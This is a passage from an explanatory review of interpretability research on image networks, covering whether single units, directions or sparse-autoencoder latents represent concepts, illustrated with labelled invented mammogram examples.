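Zhou, Bau and colleagues also followed individual units through fine-tuning, the process that gave the mammogram networks their specialised units. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on scenes. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of the 256 units kept their concept. Of the 117 that changed, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with a similar colour. For example, a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls. A spot filter could likewise have become a real detector of calcifications.

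### The random-rotation experiment

These counts don't show whether single units are special. The activations of a layer with 256 units form a space with 256 axes, one per unit, and each direction in that space is a weighted combination of units. Perhaps most directions match some nameable concept, and researchers find concepts in units only because they look there. Earlier work had reported that random combinations of units seemed as easy to interpret as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues took this as the default hypothesis and tested it by rotating the axes.

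A made-up example with two units shows what a rotation does. Unit A has an activation of 10 on lamps and 0 on dogs, and unit B has the reverse. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. The first value is 7.1 for both lamps and dogs, so it does not distinguish them. The second is 7.1 for lamps and −7.1 for dogs. The rotation loses no information, because A and B can be calculated from the two new values. With 256 units, a random rotation mixes all of them into every new axis.

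The team applied such a rotation, Q, to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Writing f(x) for the layer's activations on image x and g for the rest of the network, the ordinary output is g(f(x)). The rotated activations are Qf(x), and a network that first undoes the rotation gives the same output for every image:

g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

Rotating the axes therefore changes neither the information in the layer nor the accuracy of the network. But the fully rotated axes matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the units had, whereas the number should have stayed about the same if nameable concepts lay along most directions. With partial rotations, the number fell steadily as the angle grew. The extended paper repeated the full rotation ten times on a network trained on scenes and on one trained on objects, and the number dropped in both.

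The later layers of the network with the extra rotation still receive the original units, so one might object that the network is artificial. Zhou, Bau and colleagues therefore rotated the activations, reset the layers above them to random weights and retrained those layers. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without the rotation. The later layers can learn the task almost equally well from mixed axes, so good accuracy does not require units to match concepts, and the match must come from how the lower layers learned.

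For heads, the image patches that most strongly activated a rotated axis looked consistent, and only the IoU over the whole probe set showed that the axis matched the concept less well than a single unit did. This weakens the mammogram evidence, because a radiologist might also have been able to describe a page of patches from a random mixture of units.

The experiment compares units with random directions, so it can't rule out that a carefully chosen direction matches a concept better than any unit does. The result may also depend on how the network is trained. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values during training. When the team added it to AlexNet, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of concept detectors fell considerably. The team suspected that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. ResNet-152, the network in *DeepMiner*, uses batch normalisation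 throughout and still matched more distinct concepts than AlexNet or VGG-16, though it also has many more units.

### How the rectifier could favour single units

Rotation leaves the information in a layer unchanged, so it is not obvious why training should prefer one set of axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) offers an explanation that starts from the rectifier. The paper calls a set of axes a privileged basis if something in the network's design makes them different from other directions.

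Take two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and no rectifier between them. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹, and the output does not change:

W₂M⁻¹MW₁x = W₂W₁x

The units in the middle are now different mixtures, but the network computes the same thing, so the original units have no special status. With a rectifier between the layers, the units can no longer be mixed freely, because the rectifier sets negative values to zero separately for each unit. In general, W₂M⁻¹ max(0, MW₁x) differs from W₂ max(0, W₁x) unless M only reorders the units or multiplies them by positive numbers.

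The same invented arithmetic shows why a separate unit for each concept can be an advantage. Suppose a patch contains calcifications of strength 2 and a mass of strength 3. With one unit for each, the activations after the rectifier are 2 and 3. If the two units instead hold the sum and the difference, divided by √2, their values are 3.5 and −0.7, and the rectifier turns −0.7 into 0. A patch with calcifications of strength 1 and a mass of strength 4 also gives 3.5 and 0. The next layer then receives identical values for two different patches, and no choice of weights can separate them. Training that rewards distinguishing such patches would push the network towards units that preserve the difference.

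Elhage and colleagues stress that this is an incentive, not a guarantee. A network with more concepts than units cannot give each concept its own unit. An axis can also be privileged without being nameable, since a unit could carry more useful information than a random direction and still respond to several unrelated things.

Later work supports the rectifier's role. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) treats the activations of two units as a point on a plane with four quadrants. Where both values are positive, the rectifier changes nothing. Where only one is positive, it moves the point onto that unit's axis, so every point in that quadrant activates only that unit. The paper hypothesises that units which are often active alone should be the easiest to interpret.

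*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) comes closer to a causal test by using new activation functions that single out directions other than the units. After training, the activations clustered around the new directions rather than the units, so the activation function seems to determine which axes are special. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why separately trained networks might then arrive at the same axes. A rectifier leaves a kink where a unit's value crosses zero, and a linear change of axes cannot remove it. Its theorem implies that if the layers before and after the rectifier in one network correspond linearly to those in another, their individual units must correspond as well. The theorem assumes a sufficiently hard task, inputs that fall on both sides of zero, and later layers that use the unit.

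Convolutional networks appear to be a favourable case for the single-unit view. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), citing work by Khosla from the same year, reports that the units of vision networks lie much closer to the best alignment than the language-model axes it examined. Those axes are in a part of the model where no rectifier acts on each axis separately.

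### Curve detectors

The most thorough tests of single units are of those that detect curves, which are simpler than lamps or calcifications. In 2020, a group based largely at OpenAI began the Circuits project, which studied the units of a network called InceptionV1 and the connections between them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) introduced the project, and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2020) examined ten units in one of the network's early layers. Each unit responds to curved lines and edges at a particular orientation.

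The team chose curves because researchers already agreed that first-layer units detect edges, but many doubted reports of units that detect ears or cars. Curves lie between the two. They are also easy to draw, so the team could make test images with exactly the properties it wanted.

| Kind of test | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Adjusted the pixels of an image to raise the unit's activation as far as possible | The image showed curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety |
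| Dataset examples | Sorted ImageNet images by activation | Clear curves at the top, flatter or tilted ones in the middle |
| Synthetic images | Drew curves and angles with varied orientation, curvature and colour | Strong activation only for curves near the expected orientation, with little effect of colour |
| Rotated photographs | Turned images that activated a unit | Its activation fell as that of the unit for the next orientation rose |
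| Incoming weights | Traced the connections from earlier units | Positive weights lay along the shape of the curve |
| Later use | Examined the units that receive the output | These responded to circles, spirals and other curved forms |
| Reconstruction | Set the weights of new units by hand | The new units behaved much like the learned ones |

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the units with hand-set weights and compared them with the originals on drawn curves of many sizes and orientations. This is a demanding test, because hand-set weights will reproduce a unit's behaviour only if the researchers have understood most of what the unit computes.

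Other tests ruled out specific mistakes, such as taking unit 379 for a clock detector because many of the images that most strongly activated it showed clocks. A unit's activation before the rectifier is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the team could calculate which outputs had raised unit 379's activation and make an image of them. The image showed the clock's curved rim. For a unit described as "calcification adjacent to masses", the same calculation could show whether the calcification, the mass or both had raised the activation.

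To look beyond the strongest responses, Cammarata and colleagues drew more than 800 images from across the whole range of unit 379's activation. Cammarata labelled them by hand, without seeing the activations, as curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves or unrelated images. Strong activations almost always came from curves. However, the unit was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most images labelled as curves seemed to produce little or no activation. The team attributes this partly to labelling errors, since faint curves are hard to see, and did not publish a precision-recall curve for that reason.

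They argue that strong activations should count for more because they have more effect on later layers. If each activation is weighted by its size, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total. They attribute the remaining 45% to mislabelled images and noise, which is a large share to explain that way. The evidence for the name "curve detector" is therefore strong for high activations and less settled for low ones. Tests with drawn curves also showed that changes too small for a person to notice could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

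Many of these tests would work for calcifications, since bright specks and parallel lines are as easy to draw as curves. A researcher could add them to a normal mammogram patch, vary their size, spacing and outline, and record how a unit's activation changes. Of the seven kinds of test, Wu and colleagues used only dataset examples, and only those with the highest activations.

### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

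Network Dissection can find only concepts that are labelled in its probe set, Broden. Zhou, Bau and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of something a unit might detect that Broden doesn't label. Broden doesn't label calcifications either, since it consists of everyday photographs. The method would leave a perfect calcification unit unnamed or name it after some spotted texture. It also misses units that are more specific than its labels. For example, a unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools will have a low IoU with "chair". Similarly, if the only label for a mammogram network were "calcification", the method could miss a good detector of fine pleomorphic calcifications.

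Enlarging a coarse feature map can also shift the mask by a few pixels, which affects the score far more for a calcium deposit six pixels wide than for a bed. Counting distinct concepts favours networks with many units. ResNet had the most distinct concepts of the designs tested, but VGG had the most per unit.

Some units have no agreed name even after close study. Cammarata and colleagues describe one in a later layer of InceptionV1 that appeared to detect upward curves but also responded at two other angles. The images that activated it showed the rims of cups and pans from an oblique view, so they concluded that it was better described as a detector of tilted circles. They cite it as an example of how subjective such descriptions can be.

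Proponents of this view do not claim that every unit is a concept detector. In Places-CNN, 115 of the 256 units in pool5 detected no object, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network also relies on textures or parts. Olah and colleagues describe a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and call such polysemantic units a major challenge for their project. Network Dissection compares one unit with one concept at a time, so it cannot detect a concept that several units represent jointly. Gorton (2024) found evidence of such joint representation in InceptionV1, where some units that were uninterpretable on their own contributed to interpretable features.

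## The view that concepts are directions shared by many units

If several units represent calcifications jointly, a name for any one of them is incomplete at best. Many researchers therefore look for concepts in directions, the weighted combinations of units that the rotation experiment compared with single units. A single unit is the direction in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. These researchers search beyond single units because training need not align each concept with one unit, and a layer may have fewer units than concepts.

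### Random directions

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) was an early challenge to the view that single units represent concepts. If φ(x) is a layer's activations on image x, and eᵢ is the direction of unit i, the images that most activate the unit are those with the largest φ(x) · eᵢ. The team replaced eᵢ with a random direction v and collected the images with the largest φ(x) · v.

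They tried this on AlexNet and on a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The images for one MNIST unit shared a round stroke at the bottom of the digit. Those for one random direction shared either a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom. The two kinds of image set seemed equally coherent, so they concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in the individual units.

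Szegedy and colleagues based their conclusion on a few rows of images, which they judged by eye. They acknowledged that such an inspection does not explain how the network behaves on the rest of its inputs. The later rotation experiment by Zhou, Bau and colleagues contradicts Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion for the networks it covered, but it did not compare units with directions chosen to fit a concept.

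### Net2Vec

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, made that comparison. They used Broden, the probe set of Network Dissection, and mainly an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each of 682 concepts with outlines, they found the unit with the highest IoU on one part of the images and scored it on another part. They then learned a weight for every unit in the layer and scored the combination on the same held-out images. The combination marks a pixel as part of the concept if

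σ(Σ wₖ · [Aₖ > Tₖ]) > ½

Aₖ is the activation of unit k at that pixel, Tₖ is that unit's Network Dissection threshold, and the bracket is 1 if the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and its output exceeds ½ when the sum is positive.

A combination of units can correct the mistakes of a single unit. Suppose unit A responds to bright specks, including film noise, and unit B responds only to noise. Take invented weights of 1 for A and −2 for B. A calcification activates only A and gives a sum of 1, so the combination marks it. A speck of noise activates both units and gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the combination does not mark it.

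Fong and Vedaldi also ran a classification test, in which the combination had only to decide whether an image contained the concept. The learned weights did at least as well as the best single unit for most concepts in every layer:

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting it in an image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

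On average, combining units multiplied the score by two to four in networks trained with labels, and by five to six in networks trained without labels, for example by tracking objects in video. This suggests that the networks trained without labels spread concepts over more units.

The exceptions, where the best single unit outperformed a weighted combination of units, were mostly concepts that had fewer than 100 training examples or covered less than 1% of the image on average. Both conditions made the weights hard to learn. Calcifications are tiny and marked examples are scarce, so a single unit could also outperform a combination on mammograms even if the network had spread the concept over many units.

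A combination seldom needs the whole layer. Of the 256 units in conv5, about 50 were enough for most categories in the classification test, and about 15 were enough for scenes. For outlining, performance peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Individual units also served several concepts. Unit 66, for example, was good at outlining sheep, horses and cows, and Fong and Vedaldi suggest that it responds to an animal's torso. A shared unit may respond to one broad feature that the labels split into several concepts. On a mammogram, a unit that responds to bright specks could similarly serve several kinds of calcification.

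They also looked beyond the images that activate a unit most strongly. On many pictures of dogs, the best dog unit had an IoU of zero, often because its activation never passed the threshold. The learned combination gave recognisable outlines even on most of the images where it did poorly.

For 82% of concepts in conv5, units with a higher individual IoU also tended to receive a larger weight in the combination. Network Dissection therefore tends to find genuine members of the group, but it wrongly presents one member as the whole. Net2Vec cannot establish whether the network's later layers combine the units in the same way. A learned readout shows that the information is available in the layer, but not that the classifier uses it.

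### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, connected directions to the network's output. Their method uses a set of examples chosen by a user, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. A linear classifier is trained to separate a layer's activations on the two sets. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples.

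The next step is to measure how the score for a class changes when the activations move slightly in that direction. If h is the class score as a function of the activations and v is the CAV, scaled to length 1, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) stands for the activations on image x, and ∇h lists how much the score changes per unit of change in each activation. With invented numbers for two activations, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) give 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. A small step towards the concept would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. If that holds for 80 of 100 malignant patches, the score is 0.8. It counts only the sign, so a concept with a tiny effect on every patch can score as high as a decisive one.

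In a convolutional layer, the method gives each unit a separate weight at every position, so a seven-by-seven grid with 2,048 units has 100,352 weights. Kim and colleagues learned some CAVs from only 30 pictures per concept. With so many weights, a linear classifier can separate almost any two small sets of images, even if both are random. To guard against this, the team typically repeated the training 500 times with different random images and kept a concept only if its TCAV scores differed consistently from 0.5. This test removed "dotted" as an apparent influence on the class "zebra" in one layer, while "striped" passed.

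To check the method against a known answer, they trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in the image. The captions were wrong at a different rate for each network. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether a network had relied on the picture or the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched this result. They also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. The participants correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

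The medical test concerned diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the network was sensitive to the signs that doctors use. For grade 1, it was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and it often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2. After seeing the result, a doctor wanted to reduce the aneurysm's influence.

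A concept activation vector (CAV) can only be as specific as its examples. If most of the calcification patches come from dense breasts and most of the random patches do not, the direction will partly represent density. Kim and colleagues also describe relative CAVs, which train the classifier on one concept against another. A radiologist could train one on vascular against pleomorphic calcifications to remove whatever the two sets of patches have in common. Neither kind of CAV can find a concept that nobody has thought of.

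### Polysemantic units

The view that single units represent concepts is hardest to defend when a unit responds to unrelated things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes images optimised to activate units of an ImageNet classifier. For one unit, the optimised image was often a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whatever the starting image. This unit was in a fully connected layer, where each unit draws on the whole image, but Olah and colleagues found similar cases in convolutional layers.

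Such units have two different possible explanations. One is that the layer has enough units for all its concepts, but the concepts lie along directions that do not line up with individual units. The rotated units for lamps and dogs in the last section were an example. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that researchers have often recovered single concepts from such mixtures with standard methods for finding directions.

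The other explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features (properties of the input, such as the presence of a calcification) than it has units. Two units allow only two directions at right angles, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. Because a rotation alone can make units polysemantic, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by directions rather than units. Under this definition, the directions must overlap, and a single readout procedure must still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

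### Three features in two units

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small networks that compress a list of features into fewer units and then try to restore it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the equations as

x = Wf and f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

where f lists the true strengths of the features, x contains the activations of the units, and f′ is the restored list. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. In the trained networks, the directions formed regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

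Suppose the triangle's three features are a calcification, a mass and a blood vessel, with directions at 30, 150 and 270 degrees and a bias of zero. These features are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any three directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. A calcification of strength 1 gives unit activations of (0.87, 0.5). To read a feature back, the network multiplies each activation by the matching component of the feature's direction and adds the products. The calcification direction gives 1. The other two each give cos 120° = −0.5, although neither feature is present. The rectifier turns this negative interference into 0, so the readout is perfect.

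| Present in the patch | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readouts before ReLU (calcification, mass, vessel) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Mass | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Vessel | 0 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Calcification and mass | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present, interference lowers the reading for each from 1 to 0.5. When all three are present, their activations cancel completely. The scheme is useful only if features seldom occur together. If each is present in 5% of patches, independently of the others (an invented rate), about 95% of the patches with any feature contain exactly one, which the network reads correctly.

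A radiologist who labelled the units by their top-activating images would call Unit 1 "calcification", because it is most active on patches with a calcification and no mass. But its activation falls to zero when a mass lies next to the calcification. Unit 2 is most active when both are present and half as active when only one is. Experts might describe it as they described the entangled mass-and-calcification units in the mammogram study.

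Ablation would mislead as well. If we set unit 1, the "calcification" unit, to zero on a patch that contains only a mass, the remaining activations are (0, 0.5). The readout for the mass falls from 1 to 0.25, and the readout for calcification rises from 0 to 0.25, even though the patch contains no calcification. We could therefore learn little about calcifications from a change in the cancer score after such an ablation.

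Unlike in this example, activations in the last layer of ResNet-152 cannot be negative, so the directions of features that occur on their own cannot be more than 90 degrees apart. Any overlap between them adds to the readout of an absent feature, and the network needs a negative bias to cancel this addition. With an overlap of 0.3 and a bias of −0.3, for instance, the absent feature reads as 0 and the present one as 0.7. Shi and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in general terms, saying that a nonlinear readout suppresses small interference but also shrinks the true values.

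Accurately recovering features that share a dimension requires a nonlinearity. For two rare features stored in a single dimension, Shi and colleagues report that a readout with a rectifier recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer. Every purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, which also limits what a linear CAV can recover from a layer with many overlapping features.

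Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how far the results from their small networks carry over to real ones. There is also an objection to treating concepts as directions at all. On that view, doubling a layer's activations should represent the same concept, only more strongly. However, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* points out that scaling a layer's activations can switch later units on or off. For example, a later unit that computes max(0, 2a − 3) gives 0 for a = 1 and 1 for a = 2. The same direction can therefore have different effects on the output depending on how strongly it is active.

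### How a sparse autoencoder works

A CAV requires a named concept, but superposition implies that a layer may contain many features nobody has named. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find these features without labels. It is a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the original network, which stays unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says the method builds on decades of research on sparse coding, which represents data as combinations of a few patterns from a long list.

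For a convolutional layer, the input x can be the activations of all units at one position. The encoder turns it into a longer list z, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that list:

z = max(0, Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + d

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants b and d to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second, weighted by λ, penalises entries for being active, which pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each input's activations from only a few active entries. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest entries.

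Each entry of z is called a latent. Like a unit, a latent has an activation on every input, and its column of D gives its direction in the space of the original units' activations. With eight times as many latents as units, 2,048 units give 16,384 latents. The autoencoder does not label them, so researchers still have to work out what each one responds to, usually from the images that activate it most.

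An autoencoder with three latents, applied to the triangle, could use the three feature directions for both encoder and decoder. A calcification alone would give latents of (1, 0, 0), which rebuild the activations exactly, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.1. A calcification with a mass would give (0.5, 0.5, 0), which rebuilds the activations as (0, 0.5) instead of (0, 1). The squared error is then 0.25, and the loss is 0.35.

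### Objections to sparse autoencoders

That higher loss leads to a known problem. We can lower the loss to 0.1 by adding a fourth latent along the direction (0, 1), doubling all the encoder weights and giving every latent a bias of −1. The autoencoder then rebuilds every one of these inputs exactly. A calcification alone still activates only the first latent, with a value of 1, but a calcification with a mass now activates only the fourth. Anyone who relied on the "calcification" latent would therefore miss calcifications beside a mass unless they discovered that the fourth latent responds to them.

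Shi and colleagues list one of the method's documented failures as splitting a single feature into several latents. They add that an autoencoder can do this and still score well on the usual evaluations. One response is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested lists of latents so that the short lists capture general features and the longer ones add detail. This makes a general calcification latent more likely to survive but does not guarantee it.

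A good score on those evaluations does not show that an autoencoder's latents match features of the network. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and others, who constrained an autoencoder's directions to stay close to their random starting values. This autoencoder scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several common evaluations. The remedy is to report the score of such a near-random autoencoder as a baseline, just as *DeepMiner* needed a baseline for its text scores. Shi and colleagues also hold that strong claims about a feature require intervening on it and measuring how the network's behaviour changes.

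Separate training runs can also produce different latents from the same activations. If a "calcification" latent appears in one run but not the next, it may reflect the autoencoder more than the network. Designs such as the Archetypal autoencoder address this by restricting the directions that latents can take. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) trained it three times on the same data from a vision model and matched the latents between runs. Their average similarity was 86.85%, so the runs agreed well but not completely. Defenders can also reply that a latent may be useful without being unique, and Shi and colleagues report that some latents helped to detect a concept or change a model's output. Such usefulness is enough for a calcification alarm, but it doesn't show that the network itself has a calcification feature.

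Sparse autoencoders also lose information. Bağcı and colleagues replaced the activations of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, with the autoencoders' reconstructions. The accuracy of a classifier using these activations fell from 84.3% to between 77.6% and 82.9% for six of the seven autoencoders. The seventh, JumpReLU, kept almost all the accuracy, but its latents responded to less coherent sets of images than the original units did. In a diagnostic model, the lost information might include the faint signs needed for a diagnosis.

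Naming a latent has the same weakness as naming a unit. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) analysed what happens when researchers collect all images whose activation exceeds a cut-off. Where strong activations are rare, many of the selected images lie barely above the cut-off, so a slightly different one can replace many of them and suggest another meaning. They propose generating realistic images that favour strong activations without a sharp limit. But a radiologist using generated mammograms would have to trust that the generator draws calcifications correctly.

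### Splitting a unit without losing information

*DUNE* avoids the rebuilding error by working on the original units. The idea is that a unit which responds to two concepts probably receives its input from different earlier units in each case. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the places in the probe images where the unit is most active.
2. At each place, calculate how much every unit in the previous layer contributed, by multiplying its activation by its weight. Scale each list of contributions to length 1, so that only the pattern matters.
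3. Group similar lists with a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of groups itself. Each group stands for one concept.
4. Replace the unit with one subunit per group. A connection that clearly matters more to some groups goes to their subunits, and all subunits share the others equally.

An invented example shows why splitting a unit into subunits loses nothing. A unit has weights of 2, 3 and 1 for earlier units that respond to specks, smooth edges and general brightness. A calcification produces earlier activations of (4, 0, 1), which contribute 8, 0 and 1. A mass produces (0, 3, 1), which contribute 0, 9 and 1. The first subunit gets weights of (2, 0, 0.5) and the second gets (0, 3, 0.5). Their values are 8.5 and 0.5 on the calcification, and 0.5 and 9.5 on the mass. The sums, 9 and 10, are the original unit's values before its rectifier. The subunits' weights add up to the original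 weights, so their values add up to the original value for every input.

Bağcı and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of a DINOv2 model, a vision transformer that processes an image as a series of square patches and has no sliding filters after the first step. The coherence score in the table measures how similar a unit's top-activating images are to each other. The prediction score measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation over the whole probe set, including weak activations.

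| Representation | Coherence | Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The subunits were far more coherent than the original units, with no loss of accuracy. They were also more consistent across runs than any autoencoder in the comparison, with a similarity of 91.66%. However, their lead in prediction over the Archetypal autoencoder is small. Language models that judged the images ranked a form of matrix factorisation first, although that method reduced accuracy to 78.3%.

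Because DUNE treats each unit separately, several units may yield the same concept. So far, it handles only linear layers and one-by-one convolutions. The last convolution in each block of ResNet-152 is one-by-one, so a version for the mammogram network seems feasible. But the block then adds its own input to the result, and a complete split would have to account for that input too.

### Birds and cars in one unit

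In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) studied polysemantic units in QPM, an image classifier in which each class depends on at most five units and every connection has a weight of either 0 or 1. They argue that this simple readout rules out superposition among the final units. The final units can still be polysemantic, because there are fewer units than classes and each unit has to serve many classes.

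To create a test with a known answer, the team combined 200 classes of birds with 196 classes of cars. Birds and cars should share no concept except perhaps colour, so a unit used for both almost certainly combines at least two concepts. To split a unit, the method records which units in earlier layers were active for each training image and compresses this pattern into one number. It then clusters these numbers, choosing how many clusters to use by a statistical criterion that penalises unnecessary ones, and assigns each class to the clusters that contain its images.

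In three convolutional designs, every resulting concept contained only birds or only cars. For a ResNet-50, the separation score before the split was 0.62, where 1 means complete separation. The method had the class labels but no information on which classes were birds. Birds and cars look very different, so separating them was easier than separating vascular from pleomorphic calcifications. On average, the method found 2.64 concepts per unit in the mixed collection and 4.93 on ImageNet.

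Norrenbrock and colleagues also tested whether the split improves predictions. They used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible classes that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. If a unit responds to both gulls and vans, a picture of a gull also raises the scores of the van classes, some of which may then enter the set. At a rate of 88%, the split reduced the ImageNet sets to 66% of their original size. The method decides which concept is present from the class that already has the highest score, so the top prediction never changes and the gain comes from removing unlikely alternatives. In a test with a transformer, one of the two measures of set size improved and the other became slightly worse.

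The result complicates the argument that polysemantic units are evidence for shared directions. In the triangle, the second unit's activity helps identify which feature activated the first. MonoQPM separates the concepts using activity in earlier layers, without assuming that the final units encode them jointly. So if a mammogram unit responds to both calcifications and masses, the distinction may lie in a direction across that unit's layer or only in earlier layers. A search confined to one layer could miss it.

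## The view that selective units say little about how a network works

Researchers who look for concepts in units or directions start from what a part of the network responds to. Others start from the output, removing a unit from a trained network and measuring how much worse the network performs. If removing the units with the clearest responses lowers performance no more than removing others, researchers can learn little from those responses about how the network reaches its answers. The dispute began in 2018, mostly over networks trained on everyday photographs.

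### The selectivity index

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked why some networks do well on new images while others memorise their training images. They forced networks to memorise by randomly shuffling some of the training labels, so that no pattern in the images could predict them. They then ablated units in random order, fixing each unit's whole feature map at zero. Accuracy on the training images fell faster in the memorising networks than in those trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on correct labels, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

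Heavy reliance on single units therefore looked like a sign of poor learning, which cast doubt on the value of units that respond mainly to one class. To measure this property, the team adapted an index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation over all the other classes. For a convolutional unit, the activation on each image is the average of its feature map. The index is 0 if the unit is equally active for every class and 1 if it is active for only one. For example, a unit with a mean activation of 6 on malignant patches and 2 on all others (invented values) has a selectivity of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5.

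Morcos and colleagues examined three networks: a small fully connected one for MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional one for CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They ablated units one at a time and recorded how much the loss, the error that training minimises, rose on test images. They then ranked the units by selectivity and by the rise in loss, and compared the two rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

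The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the effect of ablating it was 0.095 for MNIST, where many highly selective units had almost no effect when ablated. It was −0.428 for CIFAR-10, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, ablating highly selective units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

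Morcos and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the index, which gives a low score to a unit that has a little information about every class. They repeated the analysis with mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's activation provides about the class in general, and obtained similar results. They concluded that research based on highly selective units "may be misleading". Their criticism covers searching for the images that activate a unit most, which the mammogram studies relied on.

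How one removes a unit also affects the result. In the CIFAR-10 networks, fixing units at their mean activation did more damage than fixing them at zero, and the team chose zero for all its experiments. Zero is a sensible choice for a unit that responds only to calcifications, because the unit's activation would be zero on a patch without any.

### Damage to single classes

Overall accuracy can hide a large loss on one class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, made this objection and tested it on AlexNet and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet or on the 365 scene classes of the Places collection. If ablating a unit lowers accuracy on one scene class by 40 points and leaves the other 364 unchanged, then with 200 validation images per class, the network misclassifies 80 more images out of 73,000, and overall accuracy falls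 by about 0.11 points.

In their measurements, unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on scenes responded to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50%. For more than half of the units in that layer, ablation lowered accuracy by over 10% on at least one class, but ablating any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1%.

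The largest of 365 changes will often look impressive by chance, especially when each class has only 200 images. To address this problem, the team tested random directions by rotating the layer's axes, setting one rotated axis to zero at a time, and rotating back. Accuracy on the worst-affected classes fell less than it did when the team ablated real units. The team also removed units one after another, always choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing the first five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random units made almost no difference.

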